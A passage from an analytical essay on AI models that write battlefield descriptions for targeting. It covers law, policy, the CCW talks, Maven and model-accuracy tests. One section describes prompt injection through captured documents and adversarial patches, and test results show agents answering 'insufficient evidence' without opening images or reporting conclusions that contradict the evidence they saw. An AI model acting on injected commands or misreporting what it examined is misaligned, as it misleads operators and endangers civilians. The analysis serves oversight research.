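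| The informant's claim is three weeks old and is the only basis for the database entry | The records the model received | Open two records | Yes |
| Displaced families had moved in | An aid agency's message, outside the 30-day search | Widen the search without knowing there is anything to find | Arguable |
| Two small figures at the rear wall | Archived video only | Pick the right minute out of six hours | No |

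Even in the last two rows, some people still had duties, because Article 57 also binds those who plan attacks. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on possible targets. On that view, both the search rule that missed the aid agency's message and the detection threshold can be judged. The people who wrote the search rule had weeks rather than ten minutes. A lower threshold was probably feasible when the engineer set it, but no longer was by the morning of the strike.

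A court generally has to find intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime, and an operator who honestly believed a misleading description has neither. The state may still have broken its duty to take precautions, but there may be no individual to prosecute.

The law can also discourage armies from providing source links, which are references in a description that open the image or report behind a statement. A source link makes more information reasonably available, so an operator who has the link and doesn't use it has a weaker defence than one who never had it. A cautious legal adviser could therefore see source links as a liability. The sensible reply is that an army must also answer for what it could easily have made available. But that argument extends a rule beyond the individual commanders courts wrote it for, and a defence lawyer would contest it.

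States can examine such design choices when they review new weapons. Article 36 of the same protocol, from which the British organisation takes its name, requires them to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. A reviewer could test how often a model leaves out signs of civilian life. But lawyers disagree about whether software that only informs an attack is a means or method of warfare. States can also examine design choices during procurement. In an event notice published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes procurement as the phase when buyers specify requirements for human-machine interaction. Buyers could require source links in a contract without any change in the law.

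### American rules

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its *Law of War Manual* also requires feasible precautions. Since a July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. American commanders therefore face the same question about what information counts as "available".

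Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 edition requires that trained operators can readily understand the interface, see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. It doesn't give operators a right to see the evidence about a target, which is separate from the weapon's status.

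The directive may not cover models that describe the battlespace anyway. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Its category of semi-autonomous weapons includes those whose software finds possible targets and points them out to an operator, so a describing model inside a drone's own weapon controls could fall under the directive. A headquarters platform that serves many units and weapons fits these definitions much less easily.

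The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI come closer to addressing the data behind a model's descriptions. The traceability principle calls for auditable methods and data sources, and for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. An auditor's reconstruction of a strike three months later would satisfy this principle, even if the operator who approved the strike never saw the underlying data.

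All of these are policies, which the department can change by itself. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from statute. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance, the work of showing that a system is reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars, but it didn't make an office responsible for that work or direct money to it.

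Targeting doctrine goes further than any of these rules. American joint doctrine separates vetting, in which intelligence staff assess how accurate the intelligence behind a target is, from validation, in which the command checks that attacking the target would serve its objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. For targets planned in advance, vetters work from a folder of images and reports, so someone has access to the underlying data. That person is usually an analyst, and the commander may see only the result. Targets that emerge at short notice go through a compressed version of this process.

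Vetting would be a good defence against a misleading description as long as the vetters open the images. If the same model writes both the description and the folder's summary, vetters who are short of time may only check one against the other.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty under which states restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

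The December draft of the GGE on LAWS *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this draft, a person has to assess the legal obligations. States should also limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area, duration and number of attacks, provide understandable interfaces, train its users, and take steps against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The draft does not call for access to underlying data.

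The draft's definition matters even more for models that describe the battlespace. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". An operator who approves each strike from 120 words of text does intervene, so the rules do not cover the arrangement over the compound. Oddly, states could therefore require explainable behaviour from a weapon that has no operator but set no requirements for the text that an operator relies on.

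The July 2026 draft report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts included a requirement that the way autonomous weapons function be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to keep that requirement and the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control. Among other additions, it also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The paper doesn't cover software that informs human decisions, and it contains no requirement that underlying data reach the operator. A weapon meets a traceability requirement if its maker can trace an error afterwards, even if nobody could check the underlying data beforehand.

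According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the paragraph on human control contained a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon. These measures all give people control over the weapon, but an operator could have every one of them and still have a poor idea of who is in a targeted compound.

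Delegations then weakened the draft in a week of bargaining. The chair presented a revised version on 3 September, and the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records an explanation of one small change. Because understanding "is difficult to ensure", the new wording would ensure only that something can be understood. The chair was being realistic, since no state can guarantee what an officer understands. But the duty would now apply to the product rather than the person, so an interface could satisfy it even if the operator doesn't have time to read the display.

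The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, according to the United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to the conference's preparatory committee. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report didn't fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) was harsher, reporting that wording on human control and protection had been dropped. Another United Nations transcript shows that references to control and judgement did survive, since Türkiye put on record that they set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control.

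The CCW's review conference in November was to decide what to do with the report. By the conference's midpoint, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted a large majority of the treaty's members in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning on the final night, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, treats this as a defeat. A more neutral account, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), agrees on the substance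 and reports that the experts will go on drafting until 2028 and will themselves recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

The outcome changes little for an operator who reads model-generated descriptions, because even the strongest draft dealt with weapons that act without such an operator. The existing duty to verify remains the most useful rule, but it doesn't specify how much of the data the person verifying must see.

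### Maven in the war with Iran

Armies have meanwhile kept buying the software. Maven Smart System combines object detections from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, and logistics and supply data, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). At a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Pentagon officials said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and one attributed the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

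Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the campaign's first 24 hours. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They give a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, but the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described the 13,000 as targets, and one target can take several strikes. Citing a book on Project Maven, they add that the programme can now handle 5,000 targets in a day.

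A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is about one every four minutes. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war.

Spending half an hour on the underlying data for each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight hours each. At 5,000 targets a day, it would take a little over 300 people. Watching six hours of video for each of the 1,000 targets would take 750. The half-hour check is feasible for an organisation with 100,000 Maven users, though few of them are trained image analysts and fewer still are authorised to approve a strike, so fewer people could do it than the total suggests. The pace of Epic Fury therefore doesn't by itself show that checking was impossible, but checking would have required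 people assigned to the job who had access to the images.

The model that generates the text has changed since then. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over limits the company wanted on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By September all Maven work had been off Anthropic's models for months, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok much faster.

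A model can be fast and popular with operators and still be inaccurate. An operator who approves only at 90 percent certainty, like the one with the 300 sites, can rely on that threshold only if they know how often the model describes a civilian site as military. Someone who worked with one model through the spring may have a sense of its blind spots, but that sense may be wrong for the next model. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. That leaves little time to measure a new model's error rate before operators start relying on it. Using several models also has an advantage, because if two models describe the same compound differently, an operator who sees both descriptions has a reason to look at the video.

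Newer tools recommend options as well as describing the battlespace. The headline of Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes software agents of the kind Davidovic worries about. Each option still rests on a description of its target, and a commander who reads five options in a minute has even less reason to open the data behind the four they reject.

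Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military once used to analyse data, according to the AI chief quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Using fewer systems means less copying between screens, and so fewer copying errors, but it can also mean fewer places where a contradiction might show up. For example, if one database marked a building as a clinic and another marked it as a store, an officer who used both could see the contradiction. After the databases are merged, the officer sees only one label unless the software shows the conflict.

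### Situation reports without sentences

The US Marine Corps has ordered the narrative removed from its situation reports. Its *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026), a message to all units dated 22 June, designates ODIN as the official tool for these reports from 7 July. ODIN is an application inside Maven, so commanders had to activate Maven licences to file a report. The message is purely administrative and doesn't mention AI, sources or uncertainty.

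Before ODIN, according to a U.S. Marine Corps press release (2026), units at each level wrote narrative reports and merged those from below by hand. In ODIN, they enter structured data, and AI combines personnel status, equipment readiness and logistics into a continuously updated dashboard. The Marine Corps says ODIN will be the "single source of truth for operational data".

These are facts about the Marines' own forces. ODIN, as the release describes it, doesn't report on the enemy or on civilians, so it is related to models that describe the battlespace but isn't an example of one. It works in the opposite direction, turning what people would have written into fields and numbers, but it still changes what a commander can find out.

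A data field can hold only the kind of information its designer anticipated. A battalion can accurately report that 92 percent of its vehicles are ready on a form that has no place to record that the drivers haven't slept for two days. Its captain would have included that in a narrative report, though an officer at the next level might have cut it. Structured entries are easier to trace than prose, however. If each figure on the dashboard keeps its unit, its time and the name of the person who entered it, a commander can find the origin of a strange number in seconds. That was nearly impossible with a narrative report that three headquarters had rewritten. Neither the message nor the release mentions whether ODIN keeps these details visible.

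The label "continuously updated" can also mislead. A dashboard can refresh every minute while one of its numbers is four days old because a unit lost its connection, and the reader will notice only if each entry is dated.

Units still write longer accounts in after-action reports, but only once the operation is over. Active units send these reports to the Corps' training command within 30 days, and reservists within 60.

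### Other armies

NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in 2025 for the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. When it announced the purchase, NATO mentioned intelligence fusion, targeting and language models, and stressed faster decisions.

Ukraine's Delta began as a shared digital map of enemy positions, based on information from soldiers, drones and informants. Users can also watch live drone video through it, and separate software picks out vehicles in the footage. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, this is closer to highlighting than to filtering, because the person reading the map can still watch the video.

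The best-known Israeli system is Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazine +972, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. Some reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied using a system that identifies militants, described the software as a database for cross-referencing sources, and said that analysts examine every target independently. The two accounts conflict, but in both, the people reviewing targets had access to the underlying intelligence.

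China's record is harder to interpret because much of it consists of research papers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an open language model from Meta into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and answering questions about it. This work shows interest in using models to describe the battlespace, but it doesn't show that any Chinese commander relies on one.

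The table shows what these accounts establish. A feature marked "unclear" may still exist, and some of these systems very probably have features that nobody has described in public.

| System | Can the reader open the sources? | Does each item carry a date? | Does it show uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (United States) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ODIN (US Marine Corps) | Unclear | Unclear; the dashboard as a whole updates continuously | Unclear |
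| Maven (NATO) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Delta (Ukraine) | Partly: users can watch live drone video | Unclear, except that live video is current | Unclear |
| Lavender (Israel) | Officers could check the intelligence but didn't have to, according to +972; the army says analysts do check | Unclear | Partly: each person had a score from 1 to 100 |
| ChatBIT (China) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

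Lavender's score shows why a tick in the last column wouldn't mean much. Officers still needed to know how many of the people with a given score were militants, even though a number from 1 to 100 looks like a measure of certainty. Commanders could also lower the cutoff, which made the same software produce more targets.

None of these accounts reports how often operators open a source before they approve an attack. That figure would be more informative than the rest of the table, since a link to a source is a safeguard only if operators open it. It should be easy to collect, because software can log every click. A rate near zero could mean that operators are too rushed to look, or that the descriptions have been reliable enough for operators to trust them, and only a comparison with errors discovered later would distinguish the two.

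### Faster without worse judgement

Stanley promotes AI as a way for military leaders to make better and faster decisions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a non-military research institute in Washington, made a more careful claim. It concluded that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", as quoted in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026).

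Officials at the September conference offered two figures as evidence, 100,000 users and 13,000 targets. Neither figure shows whether the software improved decisions. Judging that would require knowing how many approvals were wrong with the software and how many without it, on comparable targets, and Harper's report of the conference doesn't include that data.

Witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, took the opposite view on 16 September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported their argument that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions in which AI takes part. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), includes the erosion of meaningful human control among its concerns. The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during Epic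 Fury had already drawn attention to AI targeting. The notice lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing did not include a direct exchange between the two sides.

They conflict less than they seem to. An officer can reason as rigorously about a description as about a stack of images, in a tenth of the time, so the quality of judgement needn't fall. But the operator with the 300 sites judged perfectly and still approved 20 strikes on civilian sites, because the descriptions were faulty. The witnesses' claim is about faulty descriptions, so evidence that officers think as carefully as before wouldn't refute it.

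Three US Army captains who used AI tools on a brigade staff during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, wrote a candid and enthusiastic account for West Point's Modern War Institute. A plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a draft order in the correct format. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, faster than most staffs manage, and the captains valued the extra time to think.

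The drafts also contained wrong unit names, phase lines (map lines that coordinate an advance) in reverse sequence, control measures that didn't exist in the original order, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The tools flagged none of these errors. The captains call this "hidden confidence" and consider it the most dangerous failure they saw, since any one of the errors could have led units to fire on their own side.

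Section chiefs caught the mistakes, which the captains credit to training and discipline. But the chiefs also knew what the draft ought to contain, because its sources were a conversation among their own staff and a division order they could reread. The operator at the compound lacks that advantage. The captains recommend that a brigade name a validator for each type of document before it adopts such tools. The validator for a description of a compound would need to have seen the video.

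## Tests of how accurately models describe a situation

A tester needs a record of what was there, one the model never received, to mark a description right or wrong. Armed forces don't publish such records for the compounds they watch, so public tests examine parts of the job separately. Some measure how well models interpret drone, satellite and radar images. Others measure what models keep and leave out when they summarize many documents, and several of the most useful of these come from hospitals.

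### Reading images from above

Drone images are hard for models because the things that matter in them are tiny. *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general-purpose models on more than 18,000 multiple-choice questions about such images. More than 90 percent of the regions relevant to an answer each fill less than 1 percent of the image. The best model, Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, got 66 percent right, compared with 26 percent for guessing. Four people with a zoom tool scored at least 92 percent on every task they took.

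The models' scores varied widely by task. Gemini could name an object already marked in the image almost as well as people could. But on four-option questions about which way a vehicle was heading or what stood behind it, no model got more than 36.4 percent right. On questions about turning, Gemini chose "straight ahead" at least 60 percent of the time, whatever the object was doing. A description based on such answers could describe a truck as driving past the compound when it had turned in at the gate.

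Most of those models are now a generation old. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 55 existing benchmarks in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra matched people at spatial reasoning in two dimensions, scoring 96.0 to their 95.8, so newer models would probably do better on the drone questions too. But when it had to outline a described object in a satellite or aerial image, its outline overlapped with the correct one by 26.4 percent on average, about a third of the overlap a specialised model achieved.

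| Task | Best general model tested | Score | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a marked object in a drone image | Gemini-3.5-flash | 93.7 | People: 98.2 | Wu and colleagues |
| Judging heading, turning and position in a drone image | Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.4 | People: 95.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Counting objects in a drone image | Qwen3.5-plus | 39.1 | Guessing: 25.0 | Wu and colleagues |
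| Outlining a described object in a satellite or aerial image | GPT-6 Astra | 26.4 | Specialised model: 75.5 | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Answering questions about videos | Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.6 | People: 82.6 | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Reading text in images | GPT-6 Astra | 98.1 | People: 98.0 | Rasheed and colleagues |

A headquarters would more likely use a model as an agent that opens files and writes its own code. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such agents on raw satellite records, some four decades long, of 56 sites. The agents had to remove clouds, reconcile data from different satellites and answer questions such as whether a forest had shrunk. Each agent tried every question three times and got credit only if all three answers were right. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with credit for 85.4 percent of the answerable questions, and GPT-6 Sol got 84.1 percent.

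The agents' accuracy was impressive for unsupervised work, but it depended on the kind of question. The six leading agents scored 92.0 percent when they could calculate the answer from values in the record, and 61.1 percent when they had to map a change from the imagery themselves. None scored above 65.4 percent on questions about when something changed.

Some failures occurred because the models didn't open the images. On 41 questions about what had happened on the ground, three OpenAI models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46 to 67 percent of their runs, mostly without viewing any images. When they did give an answer, they were right in 85 to 98 percent of runs. An operator who reads "insufficient evidence of civilian presence" can't tell whether the model examined the images and found them unclear or never opened them.

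Radar appeals to armed forces because it works at night and through cloud, but its images look very different from photographs. *XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 radar scenes that average 7,153 pixels on each side. Shrinking such a scene to fit a model loses the small targets, while cutting it into pieces loses the surroundings that help to explain them. General and specialised models both struggled with whole scenes and with small targets.

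### Military tests

The few public tests in a military setting provide less evidence about accuracy. In 2024, developers had language models follow a multiplayer video game about mechanised combat, summarise the situation and give orders to a squad of human players. The models, now long out of date, sometimes led competently, but they had poor spatial awareness, made decisions slowly and were unreliable.

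*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes a US Pacific Air Forces team that used a model at a hackathon to summarise incoming mission reports for commanders, work that had taken several people weeks. The article warns that invented details could be catastrophic if senior commanders relied on them in a war.

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) compares models with officers on ten real battles, disguised so well that the models couldn't identify any of them. Both groups start from a written scenario, so the test measures how well they reason from someone else's description. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, come closer to testing how well models describe a situation, with a benchmark on identifying military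 vehicles in radar images, which they call a work in progress.

### Things that aren't there

Developers say a model hallucinates when it reports something its source doesn't support. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (Basak, De and Desarkar, 2026) counts invented objects, numbers, positions, attributes, relationships and actions as hallucinations in image descriptions. It argues that aerial views make the problem worse because objects are small, appear at odd angles and are often ambiguous.

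Their remedy uses one model to mark suspicious words in a caption and another to rewrite them. On a set of drone images with hand-marked errors, this cut the standard measure of invented objects by about 60 percent. A second measure of the same problem improved by only 6.1 percent, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the measure used. Because the second model is instructed to change only the marked words, it can remove a rifle that isn't in the picture but has no instruction to add a child the caption left out.

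False details can also enter an image before a model describes it. Rasheed and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and an image generator brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but four pins had become five, pins had appeared on an empty lane, and the lane number had changed. If a headquarters brightened night footage this way, a model describing the footage could accurately report an object that the brightening had added.

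Models also fill gaps with what is usual for a place. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol whether a stable forest in northern Argentina had changed, without giving it any data. It answered that greenness had declined, since clearing is common in the region. When given the satellite record, it answered correctly. At well-known sites, however, the agents did slightly better without the record (55.9 percent) than with it (50.0 percent), so a correct answer about a famous place doesn't prove that the agent got it from the images. A model trained on many accounts of armed groups hiding rockets in walled compounds could similarly describe a particular compound by what such compounds usually contain.

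### Why an omission is invisible

An operator who doubts a mention of crates can check the video, but nothing in the text points to a fact that was left out. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect". A sentence-by-sentence check therefore can't catch the omission of the women from the first text about the compound.

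Omissions also seem to be more common than hallucinations, at least in hospitals, where models already summarize long records for busy people who make serious decisions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-generated summaries of patient charts. The rates were closer in an older evaluation of GPT-4, which found omissions in 47 percent of emergency department summaries and hallucinations in 42 percent.

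Lin and colleagues then ran their own test. Gemini-2.5-pro, a model from 2025, summarised 25 hospital stays from all the notes written during each one. Software picked out sentences that seemed important but were missing from the summary, and two doctors reviewed the top ten for each stay. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. The summaries may have had more omissions than this, since the doctors reviewed only the software's top ten, though the count might be lower if both doctors had to agree.

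An omission is an error only if the missing fact mattered. In the hospital's own records, doctors' summaries directly stated the content of only about 6 percent of the sentences in the notes. Because importance has to be judged, finding an erroneous omission takes more work than finding an invention. A reader can check for an invention by taking a sentence from the summary and looking for support in the source, but to find an omission, the reader has to go through the whole source, decide what is important and see whether the summary covers it.

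Lin and colleagues train a model to judge which facts are important, using the facts doctors had included in thousands of earlier summaries. An army could do the same with its old situation reports, but it would have to be careful about what the model learned from them. The common sighting format has no field for civilians, so a model trained on such reports would learn to leave out civilians, such as women drawing water, and would never flag their absence.

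Karkehabadi and colleagues try a different method, which resembles the tracking test that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Nozick. They change one fact in a source document and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. If the summary depends on the fact, the probability should drop. They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in one reason, qualification, quantity or similar detail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model. The best existing check they compared it with scored 0.640.

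Much of that advantage came from sensitivity to wording. After they corrected for how the score reacts to a harmless paraphrase, it fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The method also works only if someone names the fact in question beforehand. A tester can do that, but an operator who knew which fact to ask about would already know most of what the description left out.

### Fourteen facts out of twenty

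Suppose 20 facts about the compound are relevant to the operator's decision. The percentages below are invented, but each would look respectable in a test report.

| Stage | Share kept | Facts left |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors and detector register the fact | 90% | 18 |
| The model selects it for the description | 80% | 14.4 |
| The wording conveys it correctly | 95% | 13.7 |

About 14 of the 20 facts reach the operator intact. A tester who compares the finished sentences with the video examines only the last stage, and would score the description at 95 percent and recommend improving the wording. But perfect wording would preserve less than one additional fact, while raising selection from 80 to 90 percent would preserve nearly two.

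Including 14 out of 20 facts is a decent result only if the facts are interchangeable. An operator who would refuse the strike on learning that families live in the compound needs that fact, and the other 19 can't replace it. If every fact has the same chance of being included, this one is missing from about 32 of every 100 descriptions. Sometimes a refusal depends on two facts together, for example that women are drawing water and that the informant's claim is three weeks old. If omissions are independent, both facts appear in 47 of every 100 descriptions.

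In practice, a model is more likely to drop some facts than others. Suppose that 4 of the 20 facts concern civilians, and that a staff officer has told the model to "report threats". A model that drops those 4 and includes the other 16 has the same 80 percent selection rate as one that drops 4 at random, but its reader learns none of the facts about civilians. A useful test would therefore list the facts that could reverse a decision and report separately how many of them the model included.

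### Lost dates, lost caveats and a change of emphasis

A fact can also reach the operator in altered form. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader than the original:

- dropping a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a finding about patients in general
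- moving from the past tense, which refers to the people studied, to the present
- turning a finding into advice

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the request. For the articles that experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. The Claude models did best and didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. All ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the newer ones tended to do worse, though that trend may have reversed since.

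A model could shorten "Three weeks ago one informant alleged that the compound holds rockets" to "Informants report rockets at the compound". The shorter version omits the date and the fact that there was only one informant, and it sounds like current knowledge. Turning a finding into advice would also make it harder to tell a description from a recommendation.

When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad generalisation nearly doubled compared with a plain request for a summary. A staff officer who adds "be accurate" to the instruction may therefore get a less accurate summary. Minimising the randomness of the models' word choice made broad generalisations much less likely, and a military developer could control that setting.

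Models also have trouble identifying when events happen in a video. When Rasheed and colleagues asked for the start and end of an event, GPT-6 Astra placed 38.6 percent of events closely enough to count as correct. This was the best result in the test, slightly ahead of a specialised model. If a description says a truck came at 07:12 but it came at 07:31, an operator who opens the video at 07:12 will find nothing.

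Emphasis is harder to score, because testers have to agree on what a neutral version would be. Abeer Alessa and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that summaries changed the sentiment of the original in roughly a fifth of cases. The order in which a model receives its documents can also matter. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents, and GPT-3.5 did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle, the model could do worse than with no documents. Developers have worked on this weakness since, but a headquarters can easily test for it by shuffling the reports and comparing the descriptions.

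A model's choice of definition can change a description as much as its choice of adjective. In their test, Zhang and colleagues asked whether winters at a site had fewer snow days than before. All 13 runs that defined winter as October to April or longer correctly found a decrease, but none of the 10 runs that used December to February did. GPT-6.1 Sol used the short winter in one attempt and a longer one in the other two, so it gave opposite answers to the same question. This was not unusual, since 35 percent of the leading agents' wrong answers were to questions that the same agent got right on another attempt. A description such as "no recent civilian activity" has the same weakness, because the reader needs to know whether "recent" means an hour or a month.

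### Decoys, camouflage and planted text

An enemy can use decoys or camouflage to make a description wrong without tampering with the model. The description can then match the images and still be wrong about the battlespace, so comparing the text with the images won't reveal the error.

Patterns that merely look odd to people can make software miss a person. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium showed in 2019 that a printed pattern held in front of the body could hide someone from a common object detector. Writing can also mislead a model. In 2021 OpenAI reported that one of its image models recognised an apple, but classified it as an iPod after someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. A sign painted on a roof might have a similar effect.

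Text models have a related weakness, because they receive instructions and information in the same form. Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that commands hidden in a web page could take over a language model that read the page. If a model writes descriptions from captured documents, social media posts or informants' messages, any of these could contain such a command. The command might tell the model to call a barracks a clinic, or to call a clinic a barracks if someone wanted the clinic destroyed or the attacker blamed. Developers have made later models more resistant to such commands, but not immune.

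Wu and colleagues covered key details in some of their images with grey patches, each no larger than 2 percent of the picture. On questions that required combining an ordinary image with a thermal one, covering four details left Gemini-3.5-flash 4.7 points below its score with no images. The parts of the scene still visible apparently led the model to a wrong answer. Patches of the same size over unimportant areas lowered scores much less.

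In a larger experiment on false data, Zhang and colleagues altered one satellite's record, in most cases by scaling its measurements by up to 20 percent from 2018 onward, while nothing changed on the ground. The agents also had data from a second satellite, which showed that the first was wrong. Even so, 53.5 percent of previously correct answers became wrong, and 91 percent of changed answers moved in the direction of the false data. Claude Opus 5.5 performed best but still lost a third of its correct answers. As a control, the researchers removed a random 5 percent of clear images, which changed only 12 percent of answers.

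The alteration imitated a faulty instrument rather than enemy deception, which might be cruder or far more sophisticated. The agents' reaction is relevant in either case, because comparing sensors is the usual defence against a false signal and most runs never did it. Of the runs that went wrong, 21 percent mentioned a break in the data and 3.5 percent attributed it to the instrument. One GPT-6 Sol run noted that the second satellite showed no significant decline, but still reported a decline. An operator who received only that conclusion would not know that the two sensors disagreed.

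People fall for decoys as well. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

### Where models match people, and what people miss

The best models now equal or beat people at reading text in images and understanding charts and documents, according to Rasheed and colleagues. Much of what reaches a headquarters is material of this kind, including scanned forms, signs and tables. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* cites research in which several language models summarised news articles about as well as human writers, and Peters and Chin-Yee cite a study in which models outperformed people at summarising medical texts. A summary that is good by general standards can still omit a caveat that a particular reader needs.

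Comparisons with people also tend to overstate how well people perform. The four people in the test by Wu and colleagues answered defined questions about images and could zoom in as they liked. An analyst in the fifth hour of watching a courtyard isn't told which minute matters. A fair comparison would give a model and an analyst the same six hours of video and the same deadline, then count what each left out.

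Experts looking for one thing are particularly likely to miss another. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. An analyst searching for rockets could likewise overlook a family's washing, so a model instructed to report every sign of civilian life might well detect more.

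General-purpose models may also be a poor guide to how well a model trained for the task would perform. Wu and colleagues trained a small open model on drone images and raised its overall score from 52.7 to 70.3 percent, above every large commercial model they tested. Its counting score nearly doubled, to 60.2 percent. An army with years of labelled footage could do the same or better. The training helped much less with relative position, where the model still got only 40 percent right, so more data of this kind doesn't fix every weakness.

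### From the laboratory to a real strike

In nearly all the image tests, the model answers a question. When it writes a description, it has to decide what is worth mentioning without being asked. A model might correctly answer "yes" to "Are there women in the courtyard?" and still leave them out of a 120-word report. High scores on these tests show that a model can find a fact, which is necessary for reporting it, but not that the model will include that fact in a description.

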